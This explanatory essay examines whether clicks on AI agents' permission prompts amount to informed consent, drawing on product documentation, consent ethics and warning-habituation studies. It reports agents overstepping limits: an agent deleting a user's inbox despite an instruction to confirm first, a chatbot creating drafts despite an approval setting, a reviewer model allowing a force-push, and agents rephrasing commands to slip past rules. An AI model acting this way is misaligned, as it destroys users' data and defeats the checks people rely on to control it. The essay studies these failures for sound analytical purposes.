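# Approval fatigue and informed consent: what a click on an AI agent's permission prompt is worth

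## How agents ask for permission and what a click is supposed to do

Approval fatigue is the decline in users' attention to permission requests as the requests keep coming. It has become a practical problem with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. Many agents stop before some of these actions and show an approval prompt, a dialog in which the user allows or denies the action. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of its prompts, according to the company's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

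Informed consent, an idea developed most fully in medicine and research ethics, is permission that a person gives intentionally, with understanding, and free of controlling influence. An approval prompt looks like a very small consent form. Whether a click on it should count as consent, and whether it protects anybody, depends partly on the person and partly on the software behind the button, which varies more than a user could tell from the dialogs.

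### From a proposed action to a real one

A language model only produces text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in an ordinary program that can open files, contact a web service or operate a browser. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) likewise defines agents as language models combined with non-AI components that execute external tools. The program gives the model a list of tools, and the model requests one by writing its name and inputs in the right format. This request is called a tool call, and it could be "delete the file at this path" or "send this text to this address". The program executes the tool call, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. A substantial task takes many such rounds.

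A permission check belongs between reading the tool call and running it, before anything has happened. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives the order of checks in auto mode, one of its settings. The user's own rules come first, and can allow particular kinds of command, refuse them or require approval. Most file reads, and most edits inside the project folder, then go through without further review. A second model reviews nearly everything else and allows or blocks it. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason as text and usually tries another way. In Manual mode, the user reviews actions instead of the second model, and must also approve file edits.

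### Five arrangements

The simplest arrangement is to prompt the user before each action that could do damage, as Claude Code's Manual mode does. For consumers, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* includes an "Always ask" setting, under which ChatGPT shows a card before it reads from or changes anything in a connected app. The card describes the app and the proposed action, and the user can decline the action or allow it once. The problem with asking each time is the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks Claude Code to rework a login module and gets dozens of them.

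OpenAI applies a strict version of this to purchases. Its dots, always-on personal agents inside ChatGPT, became able to shop in November 2026. Steele (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user must review the items, see the total, select a card and pass a security check such as Face ID. The longer-term goal is to give the agents more control.

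A user can also approve a whole plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores, writes up what it proposes to do, and normally cannot edit the user's code until the user accepts. That click covers more if the user chooses the option that also moves the session into auto mode than if they choose the one that keeps a prompt for each edit. A plan is easier to read than a long string of separate commands, but it is only a description, and the agent writes most of the actual commands after the user accepts it.

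Standing rules are advance instructions to allow, refuse or ask about a whole class of actions. Users can write them into a settings file or create one mid-task by pressing "Always allow" instead of "Allow once" on a ChatGPT card. OpenAI withholds that button from members of managed workspaces and for actions that need additional safety review. Wang and colleagues object that such clicks keep widening what the agent may do, while nothing in the product narrows it again. Anthropic's experience partly supports them. It reports that many Claude Code users had set up blanket rules to avoid prompts, including some broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Claude Code now suspends rules that broad when a session enters auto mode.

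In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model decides, in place of the user, whether an action may go ahead. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's commentary, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option, but from version 2.1.283 it is the built-in default for interactive sessions, so new users see few routine prompts unless they or their organization choose otherwise. ChatGPT has a similar but milder option, "Allow low-risk actions", which approves minor actions automatically and may ask about or refuse the rest.

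Finally, an agent can run without prompts. Claude Code's bypass mode executes almost everything without asking, and Anthropic tells users to use it only on isolated machines where the agent can't damage anything important. ChatGPT offers consumers a similar setting, "Allow all actions", for some individual apps. Claude Code also has a "don't ask" mode for unattended jobs, which still limits the agent by refusing nearly every action that would otherwise have produced a prompt.

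Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval while the agent was running, and 14 accepted written policies. None used a model to check actions against the user's intent, and they concluded from this that human participation is indispensable. That part is now out of date. OpenAI released an automated reviewer for its coding agent Codex the same month, and Claude Code's reviewer, which does roughly this kind of check, is now the default.

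Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents by hand in May and June 2026, alongside 21 proposals from the research literature. They found that the products tended towards either frequent prompts or automated review that users could barely inspect or adjust. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings. They found no way to grant approval in advance in ordinary ChatGPT, but OpenAI's current settings allow it, so product details here go out of date within months. The finding that users must choose between constant interruptions and leaving the decision to a model seems more durable.

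### Asking first, as a lock and as a request

Telling an agent to ask first is different from using software that makes it ask. The standard example involves Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence effort. In February 2026, Yue connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to a real email inbox. Ahmed's Fortune column *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) reported that Yue had told the agent to confirm before acting and then watched it quickly delete the inbox. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) gives a fuller version of the instruction, in which Yue asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to".

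Messages from Yue's phone did not stop the agent. One of its commands is labeled "Nuclear option" in the screenshots that accompanied the post, which Willison (2026) reproduced. Yue had to run to the computer and, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, kill all the agent's processes there.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The agent had worked properly on a small test inbox, and the real one was much larger. A language model can work from only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a session exceeds the limit, the program compresses the older parts, a step called compaction. Compaction probably dropped the sentence about waiting, though it is hard to be certain. The agent later replied that it remembered the rule and had violated it, but Yue's question had just restated the rule, so the reply is poor evidence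 of what text the model was working from when it deleted the mail. Either way, the instruction was only text for the model to follow, and no software checked the delete commands before they reached the mailbox.

Anthropic warns that Claude Code has the same weakness. If a user writes "don't push" in the conversation, Claude Code's reviewing model will treat that as a reason to block a push. But the model rereads the conversation each time, so the instruction is lost if compaction removes the message. For a "hard guarantee," the company recommends a deny rule, which ordinary code checks. In plan mode, these two kinds of protection can look much the same to the user. Normally the software blocks edits until the user approves the plan. In a terminal session where bypass mode is available, however, Claude Code only instructs the model not to edit, and any edit the model attempts anyway will run.

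An agent may act without asking even when the user has set an action to require approval. In the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval". The chatbot created a draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that it had marked the request as requiring no approval. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who relied on the setting would have wrongly believed that the chatbot needed their approval to create one.

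Enforced checks can fail too. Claude Code matches some rules against the command as written, so an agent can sometimes get past a rule by writing the same command another way. Still, these rules don't weaken as the conversation gets longer.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Even if the permission system works and every risky action waits for a click, the approval rate, the most obvious measure, is nearly useless by itself for telling whether the person clicking is paying attention.

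Three other quantities are needed. The base rate is the share of all requests that are dangerous. The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. (Engineers often report the catch rate upside down, as a false-negative rate: the share of dangerous actions that got through.) Writing b, c and f for the base, catch and false-alarm rates,

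approval rate = 1 − b × c − (1 − b) × f.

If 2 of 200 requests are dangerous, b is 1%. A perfect reviewer refuses those 2 and approves the other 198, or 99%. Someone who always clicks "Allow" without reading approves 100%, only one percentage point more. The table adds some less clear-cut cases.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused (of 2) | Harmless requests refused (of 198) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Approval rate |
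|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| Reads nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Refuses the wrong two | 0 | 2 | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Cautious | 2 | 10 | 100% | 5% | 94% |
| Fussy about the wrong things | 0 | 12 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

The perfect reviewer and the one who refuses the wrong two have identical approval rates, as do the last two reviewers. When most requests are harmless, we'd expect a high approval rate from careful and careless users alike. A somewhat lower rate may only mean that the user disliked how the agent was doing the job. Claude Code's 93% approval rate is therefore compatible with almost any catch rate.

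These proportions are plausible. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a walled-off area where the agent can work without asking, and 720 needed review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720, or 99%. Under manual approval, a person would have faced all 720 prompts. The snapshot doesn't include how many of the 720 were dangerous, so the approval rate can't be used to judge how good the reviewer was.

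Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which requests were dangerous and having enough of them. If only 2 of 200 requests were dangerous, the measured rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

### Three jobs for one click

A catch rate measures how well the click works as control, where a person prevents a dangerous action by refusing it. People also treat the click as an expression of consent and as a record of who is responsible if things go wrong. A click can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

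When a developer approves a long command without reading it, the permission prompt has still worked, because nothing ran before the click and a different click would have stopped the command. But the developer didn't understand what the command would do, so the click wasn't informed consent in the sense given above. Yue, by contrast, had stated very clearly what the agent was and wasn't permitted to do, but had no working way to enforce those limits.

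A click is also a poor record of the scope of consent. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its reviewing model had let through, it found that the model had usually recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the model took this to cover force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The engineers call this "approval-shaped evidence". An "Always allow" click from last week is similar, because the user agreed to something but may not have agreed to the current action.

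Assigning responsibility depends on having a record that identifies a person. Face ID on a purchase is good evidence of who approved it, but doesn't show whether they looked at the total. After the inbox deletion, Ahmed asked whether the user, the developer or a lack of regulation is responsible for such a failure. Ahmed also quoted the researcher Kate Crawford on "accountability laundering", Crawford's term for companies excusing themselves by saying that the algorithm did it. Approval prompts let companies also excuse themselves by saying that the user clicked.

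Claude Code has one dialog that serves almost entirely to assign responsibility to the user. It is a warning that appears the first time someone starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled. They must accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks, or the program exits. If they accept, Claude Code saves the answer and skips the warning in later sessions. That one click makes the user responsible for a long run of future commands, almost none of which they will see in advance.

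## What valid consent requires, and whether a habitual click meets it

Suppose a developer asks an agent to get an old project running again and has already approved fifty prompts, nearly all for harmless things such as listing files or running tests. The fifty-first shows the command `bash scripts/setup.sh`, which runs the commands in a file that came with the project. The developer has never opened that file. It may only install two libraries, but the prompt would look the same if it deleted a folder or sent passwords to a stranger's server. The developer clicks "Allow" about as fast as the previous fifty times.

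### Two meanings of informed consent

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, distinguish two senses of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorization, in which a person intentionally authorizes someone to do something, with understanding and without being controlled by others. The second, which they call effective consent, is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a hospital's rule that patients sign a form before surgery.

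A person can authorize something autonomously without giving effective consent, and the reverse can also happen. In one of their examples, a nineteen-year-old named Carol thinks carefully about giving a kidney to her injured twin, discusses it with the transplant team, and agrees. She has authorized the operation autonomously, but her consent isn't effective because nobody under twenty-one can consent to surgery in her state. A North Carolina statute allowed the reverse. A signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not. It could count even when the doctor had explained nothing, provided that a reasonable person would have agreed.

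Approval prompts check only that someone clicked "Allow". Under that rule, the fifty-first click is effective consent, and so is a click by a small child. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) describes a related problem across US law, which increasingly relies on consent while doubts grow about its moral force and about whether people can really give it.

Faden and Beauchamp judge an institution's consent rules by how well they enable people to make autonomous decisions, since that is the purpose of having them. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorizations, rejects fewer of them on technicalities, and lets through fewer approvals that aren't autonomous. They allow that cost and efficiency matter too, but they put the burden of proof on whoever defends a departure from this standard. A prompt before every file listing does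 badly by this measure because it adds a great many approvals but hardly any autonomous authorizations.

Applying this standard to software requires some caution. Faden and Beauchamp confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research, where it originated. They concede that it could be extended to any substantially autonomous authorization, and they list hiring a human agent as one example. The idea of authorizing and its conditions carry over to software, but the legal duties of doctors do not.

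### Going along with something and authorizing it

To authorize an act is to use one's own authority to give someone else the right to do it, and to take on some responsibility for what they then do. The person authorizing it must understand that they are doing this, and intend to. Going along with something is not enough. Faden and Beauchamp compare some patients to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal without giving anyone permission.

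When a developer approves an AI agent's action, it isn't obvious who receives the authority. A patient who authorizes surgery passes some of the responsibility to the surgeon, who has to operate competently. An agent can't be held responsible for its work in that way, so either the company behind it takes the surgeon's share or the developer keeps all of it. A dialog with a command and two buttons doesn't settle which.

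Philosophers also disagree about what kind of thing consent is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, Heidi Hurd treats it as an act of will, a subjective state of mind. John Kleinig and Tom Dougherty hold that medical consent needs some outward expression, though this can be as slight as not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe. In hybrid views, both the mental state and the behavior matter.

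If consent is purely a state of mind, a habitual click is only evidence of it, and a developer who clicked while thinking about something else may not have consented at all. If the outward act is enough, the click counts as consent, much as it may in contract law. A hybrid view, which requires both, seems the most plausible for agents. An agent can't rely on a wish the developer never expressed, so some outward sign is necessary. But the sign can't be sufficient by itself, because then a toddler's click would be as valid as the developer's.

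### Whether a habitual click is intentional

Most philosophers who write about habit would say that the developer's click can be intentional even if it was habitual. Pollard (2002), in *Habits in action*, describes habitual behavior as repeated and automatic, meaning that the person neither deliberates nor tries. It is still the person's own behavior because it stays under their control. People can override a habit, but they can't stop their hearts or suppress a knee reflex. Pollard's example is a driver who leaves the ferry at Calais and keeps driving on the left, a mistake that habit explains but doesn't excuse.

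By this test, the click is the developer's own act if the developer could have stepped in and stopped it. In the ordinary sense they could have, since nothing prevented them from reading the line or clicking "Deny". But to step in, they would have to notice that something is different, and the prompt for setup.sh looks like the fifty before it. Repetition can weaken a person's response to a stimulus without any decision to ignore it. Experimenters have measured this effect, which is called habituation. If it has gone so far that the developer no longer takes in the text, their ability to step in is rather theoretical.

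Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, rejects the idea that habitual action must be automatic. Owens imagines Chris, who arrives at a beach in swimming trunks and finds nearly everyone naked. Chris sees that there is a choice, thinks "I don't go naked in public", and keeps the trunks on without weighing the options. This action is habitual but also plainly intentional. By contrast, people just find themselves probing a gap in their teeth with their tongue. The fifty-first click could be either kind of action. A developer who sees that the command runs a script and thinks "I always allow these" is like Chris, while one who hits Enter before registering the prompt is more like someone probing the gap.

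Even a click like Chris's has a serious defect as consent. Owens holds that a habit "bypasses or blocks" deliberation about the case at hand. An academic department that habitually hires its own graduates still chooses to make each appointment, but it may have stopped considering the merits of outsiders. For Owens, people who act from habit remain free because they can judge whether the habit is good. Quick approval may well be a good habit for listing files, but it is much harder to defend for running scripts. The developer may have extended the habit from one to the other without considering whether it still made sense.

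A further problem is that the same movement can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. In LSE's *Force of Habit*, a cyclist means to meet a friend at a picnic spot but absent-mindedly rides towards work. The cyclist is doing the pedaling but never decided to go to work. Similarly, the developer may intend to get rid of a dialog without intending to let an unread script run, and authorization requires the second intention. Pollard's test can show that the click belongs to the developer, and perhaps that the developer is to blame for it, without showing that the developer had that intention.

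### What the developer would have to understand

People consent to an act under some description, and this one can be described by its command, its effect or its risk. The developer understands the command, in that they know a file with that name is about to run. To understand its effect, they would have to open the file, and perhaps other files that it calls or downloads. Understanding the risk is easier, because they would only need to know that nobody in the session has checked this code and that, without a sandbox, it can do nearly anything their own account can do.

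It seems right to require that developers understand a command's risks. The command alone tells them too little, and knowing every effect would mean auditing the software, which is work they had hoped to delegate. Similarly, participants in medical research need to know a study's main risks but not much about the history of the disease. This understanding can come from any source. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a physician undergoing a procedure could give informed consent without any disclosure. A developer who wrote setup.sh last month likewise needs only the script's name from the prompt.

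Medical law has three standards for how much a doctor must disclose: what the profession customarily mentions, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and what the particular patient would find relevant. Each would require a different permission prompt. Engineers are used to showing each other bare commands, so the prompt for setup.sh might pass the professional standard. A reasonable user would probably also want to know that the agent hasn't read the file and that the script can access the internet. Someone with clients' medical records on the same laptop would want to know whether the script can access those records.

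A consent form that covers every serious risk can become too long to follow, so more disclosure isn't always better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the requirements should rise with the stakes. A nurse with a line of patients doesn't need to explain the remote risks of a blood draw at length, while risky or irreversible interventions call for much more. Listing files, like a blood draw, needs little explanation. The fifty-first prompt was a problem because it presented an unread script in the same dialog as a file listing, and the user gave it the same glance.

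So the click probably fails the understanding requirement, though not for every developer. An experienced developer knows generally that running unread scripts is dangerous. It is debatable whether that knowledge counts if it never came to mind, and Faden and Beauchamp require only substantial understanding.

Freedom from control is the easiest condition to meet. Philosophers mostly define coercion as threatening to make someone seriously worse off than they are, or should be, unless they agree. Nobody has threatened the developer, and although refusing may stall the job, an annoying delay isn't coercion.

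### Consent that has become routine

Ploug and Holm (2013) describe a similar problem in medicine. In *Informed consent and routinisation*, they call consent routinised when a person gives or refuses it as an unreflective, habitual act. They argue that this can happen even if the patient has adequate information, is competent, and is under no pressure. Asking for consent is supposed to give patients a chance to check a proposal against their own plans and values. Someone who answers from habit doesn't take that chance, so the request no longer protects their autonomy.

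In writing about biobanks, which store tissue samples for research, the established term "consent fatigue" refers to people who stop agreeing because researchers ask too often. Routinisation, as Ploug and Holm describe it, is nearly the reverse, because repeated requests make people more likely to agree. Despite its name, approval fatigue is more like routinisation.

They also distinguish habits that stay with one repeated decision from habits that spread to different ones. A patient with a chronic illness may routinely agree to the same blood test every month, which is fairly harmless. A pregnant patient may carry the habit across a series of blood tests that look for different things. Approving the same test command twenty times is like agreeing to the monthly blood test. Extending that habit to setup.sh is like the pregnant patient's case, and is more worrying because the user is giving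 the same response to a different decision.

Their evidence that this happens comes from the internet, not from clinics. They surveyed 1,372 Danish internet users, recruited mainly through Facebook, about whether they read the terms of use for services such as online banking, shopping and social networks. On average, only 37% said they read the conditions. Across six main kinds of service, 60% of users skipped the conditions for at least two and 10% skipped them for all six. Depending on the service, between 40% and 72% explained skipping them by saying that they had to read such texts too often, that the texts were all the same, or both.

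The survey suggests that routine consent is common, but it measures reading, and people can skip a text for good reasons. Ploug and Holm acknowledge that someone who trusts the provider, or thinks there is little to lose, may have reflected on the service without reading its terms. For social networks, 24% of users gave only reasons of that kind. The sample also wasn't representative, and people may have overstated how much they read, so the survey doesn't show how common routine consent is.

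### Choosing in advance how to be asked

Ploug and Holm's remedy is meta-consent, which means asking people how and when they want to be asked for consent. In *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* (2017), they propose that people choose a type of consent for each type of health data or research. People can decide on every project, agree to broad categories, agree to everything, or refuse everything. They can change these choices at any time, and the system regularly reminds them to review them.

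Ploug and Holm tried this with a phone app in Denmark. They invited 1,000 people, and 221 completed it, typically in four or five minutes. The app estimated how many future requests each person's choices would produce and how far those choices would limit research. People's choices depended on the type of research. For private commercial research, 62% wanted to decide every time and 15% were willing to allow everything. For public research, the figures were 30% and 45%. More than three quarters found the choices easy to understand, but this was their own opinion, and those who used the app were probably more comfortable with technology than most Danes. The trial also didn't test whether people answered later requests more thoughtfully.

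Standing rules that allow file listings but require approval for scripts already look a bit like meta-consent. They lack its reminders, which would partly address Wang and colleagues' complaint about permissions that only widen. The Danish app also showed people an estimate of how many interruptions a setting would cause, which agents don't commonly do. That estimate could matter a lot, because people who choose to decide every time may be opting into the stream of requests that makes consent routine.

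People who choose in advance know less about what they are agreeing to. *Ethical Issues in Consent for the Reuse of Data* reports an objection from the philosopher Neil Manson that meta-consent still leaves people agreeing to future uses that nobody can foresee. A rule that allows "scripts in this folder" has the same problem, since the agent may write a new script there tomorrow. Ploug and Holm reply that general information can be enough for a general choice, and that anyone who disagrees can ask to decide case by case. Their reply is reasonable for file listings, whose effects hardly vary, but less so for scripts, because a user who knows only that a file is a script knows almost nothing about what it will do.

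Richards and Hartzog (2019) argue in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* that digital consent is most trustworthy when people have to choose infrequently, when the possible harms are vivid and easy to imagine, and when people have an incentive to choose consciously and seriously. An agent's fifty-first permission prompt falls short on all three. The developer has already answered fifty others, the text is only a file name, and approving at once saves a little time while any one approval is unlikely to cause harm. A request to let an agent make a purchase with the user's card does better because it is rarer, the total is on the screen, and the user knows that their own money is at stake.

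Making requests rare means deciding which ones to drop. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report the conclusions of thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026. The experts expected explicit consent for every decision to fail, as it had with cookie banners. One direction they propose is for agents to learn what the user wants and ask only when they depart from the expected path. For highly sensitive decisions, they suggest authentication in place of a yes/no question. They leave open where to set the threshold for asking, which is hard to decide partly because steps that look ordinary can cause harm. In their example, an agent trying to book a table gives the user's address to one restaurant, fails to get the booking, and moves on to another, while the first restaurant keeps the address.

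### Consent without much understanding

Everything so far assumes that valid consent requires substantial understanding. Several philosophers deny this, and if they are right, the fifty-first click may be closer to valid consent than it appears.

In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, Miller and Wertheimer (2011) reject autonomous authorization as the test of valid consent in clinical research. On their view, poor understanding doesn't invalidate consent if the investigators have treated the person fairly. Gopal Sreenivasan similarly argues that investigators do their part by giving people the opportunity to decide autonomously. The argument is most persuasive when a patient gets a simple explanation and could follow it with a little effort but doesn't bother, because it is hard to see what the doctor did wrong.

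A developer who could have read the prompt and didn't seems to be in the same position as that patient, except that the patient's explanation contained the necessary information and the prompt contained a file name. The doctor also explained only once, whereas the agent's designer chose to interrupt the developer fifty times over trivial matters before the request that counted, and so is partly responsible for the inattention. Fairness would therefore require the maker to state the important risk in the prompt, in words the user can follow, and to keep requests few enough that users can realistically be expected to read them. The maker wouldn't have to prove that anyone had read them.

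Even that may require too little of the party asking for consent. The bioethicists Keren and Lev argue that a doctor who learns that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should make some effort to explain again, and this seems right even if the first explanation was excellent. A company that could see from its logs that people were approving scripts faster than they could read the command would have much the same duty. It couldn't keep treating those clicks as informed just because the text had been available to read.

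Manson and O'Neill start from the claims that people have against one another before anyone consents. For example, I have a claim that you not cut me open, and another that you not delete my files. Consent waives particular claims for a particular purpose and leaves the rest in force. It helps protect people from wrongs such as deceit and coercion. For that purpose, they argue, people need honest communication and ready access to the relevant information more than they need to understand every risk.

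On this view, the developer has waived objections to running setup.sh to set up the project. If the script sends passwords to a stranger, the developer can fairly say that the click didn't cover that. The narrowness of the waiver protects the user, but its limits are unclear when nobody has read the file. A maker relying on the waiver would have to say which claims the user is waiving, for example by stating that the script will be able to delete files outside the project. It would also have to keep the agent within those limits and leave a record the user can check.

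A person may also go ahead knowing that they don't understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Villiger, and Kious and colleagues, for the view that patients can validly consent if they prefer the treatment despite knowing that their comprehension is poor. *The Right to Know* adapts meta-consent for the same purpose, letting research participants explicitly accept information about their health that they may misunderstand. Faden and Beauchamp also allow such choices, since they think a patient could autonomously authorize a physician to make all the treatment decisions, though bioethicists are usually wary of permission that broad.

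This would cover a developer who thinks, "I haven't read this, I know what scripts can do, and there's nothing important on this machine," but not one who had stopped looking. Their clicks look identical, so a maker who wants to rely on a knowing choice has to ask for it separately and explain what the user is giving up. Claude Code's bypass-mode warning does roughly this, so accepting it is closer to Faden and Beauchamp's idea of authorization than the fifty-first click on a permission prompt is.

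In medicine, the waivers that are easiest to defend are those a patient can take back, and people may be unable to sign away the right to withdraw permission for an intrusion on their bodies. An agent's user similarly needs a reminder that the waiver is still in force and a stop command that works. Claude Code's one-time warning doesn't provide the reminder, and Summer Yue had no stop command that worked from a phone.

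## Laboratory experiments on repeated warnings

Someone may approve an agent's fifty-first prompt without reading it for any of four reasons. The first is habituation to the repeated prompts. The second is vigilance decline, in which attention worsens over a long watch even if nothing on the screen repeats. The third is the prevalence effect, in which people tend to miss targets more often when they are rare. The fourth is automation bias, in which people tend to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it enough. The four need different remedies. A prompt that changes its appearance might counter habituation, for example, but it wouldn't help someone who trusts the agent too much.

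### How a warning stops registering

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains habituation with a theory from neurobiology. A person who sees a warning for the first time forms a mental model of it, and the brain automatically compares later warnings with that model. When they match, the brain responds less and the person relies on the model instead of looking closely. Attention returns when a warning doesn't match the model. The model also fades like any other memory, so a day without warnings should restore some of the response.

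People quickly habituate to repeated warnings. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports brain scans in which visual processing dropped dramatically at only the second exposure to a warning and fell further with later exposures. People habituated substantially less to polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance.

Vance and colleagues then followed 15 people through a five-day week. Each day the participants lay in a scanner and looked at 260 images for three seconds each while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The images included twenty warnings that looked the same each time and another twenty that changed, with a symbol, a red background, a wobble or a zoom. Each warning appeared four times a day. People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly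 recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly but didn't recover any better overnight.

The study showed a small group far more warnings than anyone meets in a normal day, and it measured attention rather than decisions. A person can glance at a familiar warning and still correctly refuse. So the researchers also built an app store, which 102 students used on their own phones for 15 weekdays, installing and ranking three apps a day. Before each download, a dialog listed the permissions the app requested. Some lists included a dangerous permission, such as deleting the user's photos or charging their credit card. The students had passed a quiz on which permissions were dangerous and had been told to refuse any app that requested one. On average they saw fewer than five dialogs a day.

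Over the three weeks, the catch rate fell from 87% to 55% among students whose dialogs always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% among those whose dialogs kept changing. Both groups knew the rule and got the same kind of information, so the 21-point gap is good evidence that appearance matters. The second group's 11-point decline is harder to explain. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a dangerous app, and some may have consciously decided that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of both groups, which supports habituation as the explanation for the gap but not for the second group's decline.

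### When harmless notifications look like warnings

*The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested whether habituation to one message carries over to another. In the experiment, 600 people sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. Half had to dismiss 14 notifications about their score before a browser warning appeared. The other half saw the warning after their first picture, with no notifications before it.

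Two of the warnings, a request for the user's location and a request to install a browser add-on, looked much like the score notifications. The odds in the researchers' model imply that acceptance rose after the notifications from about 25% to 46% for the location request and from about 25% to 39% for the add-on, though the add-on result was statistically borderline. Acceptance of two warnings that looked different didn't rise. Participants who saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning responded no faster after 14 notifications than after none, so general tiredness probably doesn't explain the increases. The researchers acknowledge that participants may still have learned where to click.

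A later paper, also called *The Fog of Warnings*, reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study on the same problem. The carry-over from notifications to warnings can occur even when people can consciously tell the two apart. Making the warning look different or require a different response reduces the carry-over.

Agents' approval prompts, such as those for a file listing and for setup.sh, are often more alike than the messages in these experiments. After fifty harmless approvals, users would therefore pay less attention to the fifty-first prompt, even if it is the first dangerous one they have seen. Reserving a distinct look for risky actions should help, but the software has to be able to identify them. If it can't, it can only vary the look at random, as the app store did.

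### Making people deal with the text

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tried more forceful dialogs. One kept the "yes" button disabled until the user swiped the mouse across the important text. Another required the user to retype that text.

In the first experiment, 2,277 online workers thought they were reviewing games. One game's website showed what looked like a Windows dialog asking to install software, either from "Microsoft" or from "Miicr0s0ft". With an ordinary dialog, 61% installed the suspicious software and 63% installed the genuine software, so the publisher's name made almost no difference. When people had to retype the name, the figures were 32% and 60%. Retyping thus raised the catch rate (refusals of the suspicious software) from 39% to 68%, while the false-alarm rate (refusals of the genuine software) was nearly unchanged, rising from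 37% to 40%.

Just slowing people down was less useful. In the second experiment, a program asked for access to either a website cookie or every file on the computer. An animated highlight followed by a ten-second delay cut approval of the dangerous request from 51% to 19%, but also cut approval of the harmless one from 57% to 24%. The groups that faced the delay had fewer than 40 people each, so these figures are rough. Still, people seem to have become less willing to approve either request without getting much better at telling them apart.

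The third experiment added repetition. Participants spent up to five minutes dismissing identical dialogs, each with a line counting how many they had dismissed. Halfway through, that line changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early. Only 14% of participants with a plain dialog followed the instruction the first time it appeared, and about 60% never did, even though it later switched to capital letters. Yellow text on a black background raised the immediate response rate only to 15%, while swiping raised it to 58% and retyping to about 73%. Even after practice, swiping added three or four seconds to every dialog.

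Everyone in that experiment had seen many dialogs before the text changed, so it couldn't show how much of the inattention came from repetition. A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), varied the number of earlier dialogs. More repetition cut detection of the change to a third with the plain dialog, but didn't reduce it with the two designs that made people interact with the text. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated part of this study with the original software. The table gives the share of participants who responded to the change at once.

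| Earlier dialogs | Plain, original | Plain, replication | Swipe, original | Swipe, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

Swiping beat the plain dialog in every comparison. Repetition did not seem to affect it in the original study, but did in the replication. After just one earlier dialog (top row), 53% of people with the plain version missed the change in the original study and 72% missed it in the replication. Much of the inattention was therefore present before habituation had much chance to develop, probably because participants were told to get through as many dialogs as they could. People using an agent to save time have a similar reason to hurry.

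Participants in these studies also lost almost nothing by being careless. Busse and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment with 1,236 people, some of whom could earn up to 50 cents by accepting messages signed by the University of Bonn. If they accepted one signed "Unknown", they lost everything they had earned. (The researchers later offered everyone the full amount.) The chance of losing money reduced the share of wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points.

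Experiments without stakes therefore probably make people look more careless than they would be with their own files. It is hard to say by how much, because losing 50 cents immediately is very different from discovering months later that a password was stolen. There is also a bias in the other direction, because answering dialogs was the participants' whole job, whereas an agent's user is usually trying to get something else done.

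### When danger is rare

About 37% of the dialogs in the app store listed a dangerous permission. With a real agent, only one request in hundreds or thousands may be dangerous. People are more likely to miss a danger when it is rare, so a catch rate measured when dangerous requests are common may overstate how often users would catch one from a real agent.

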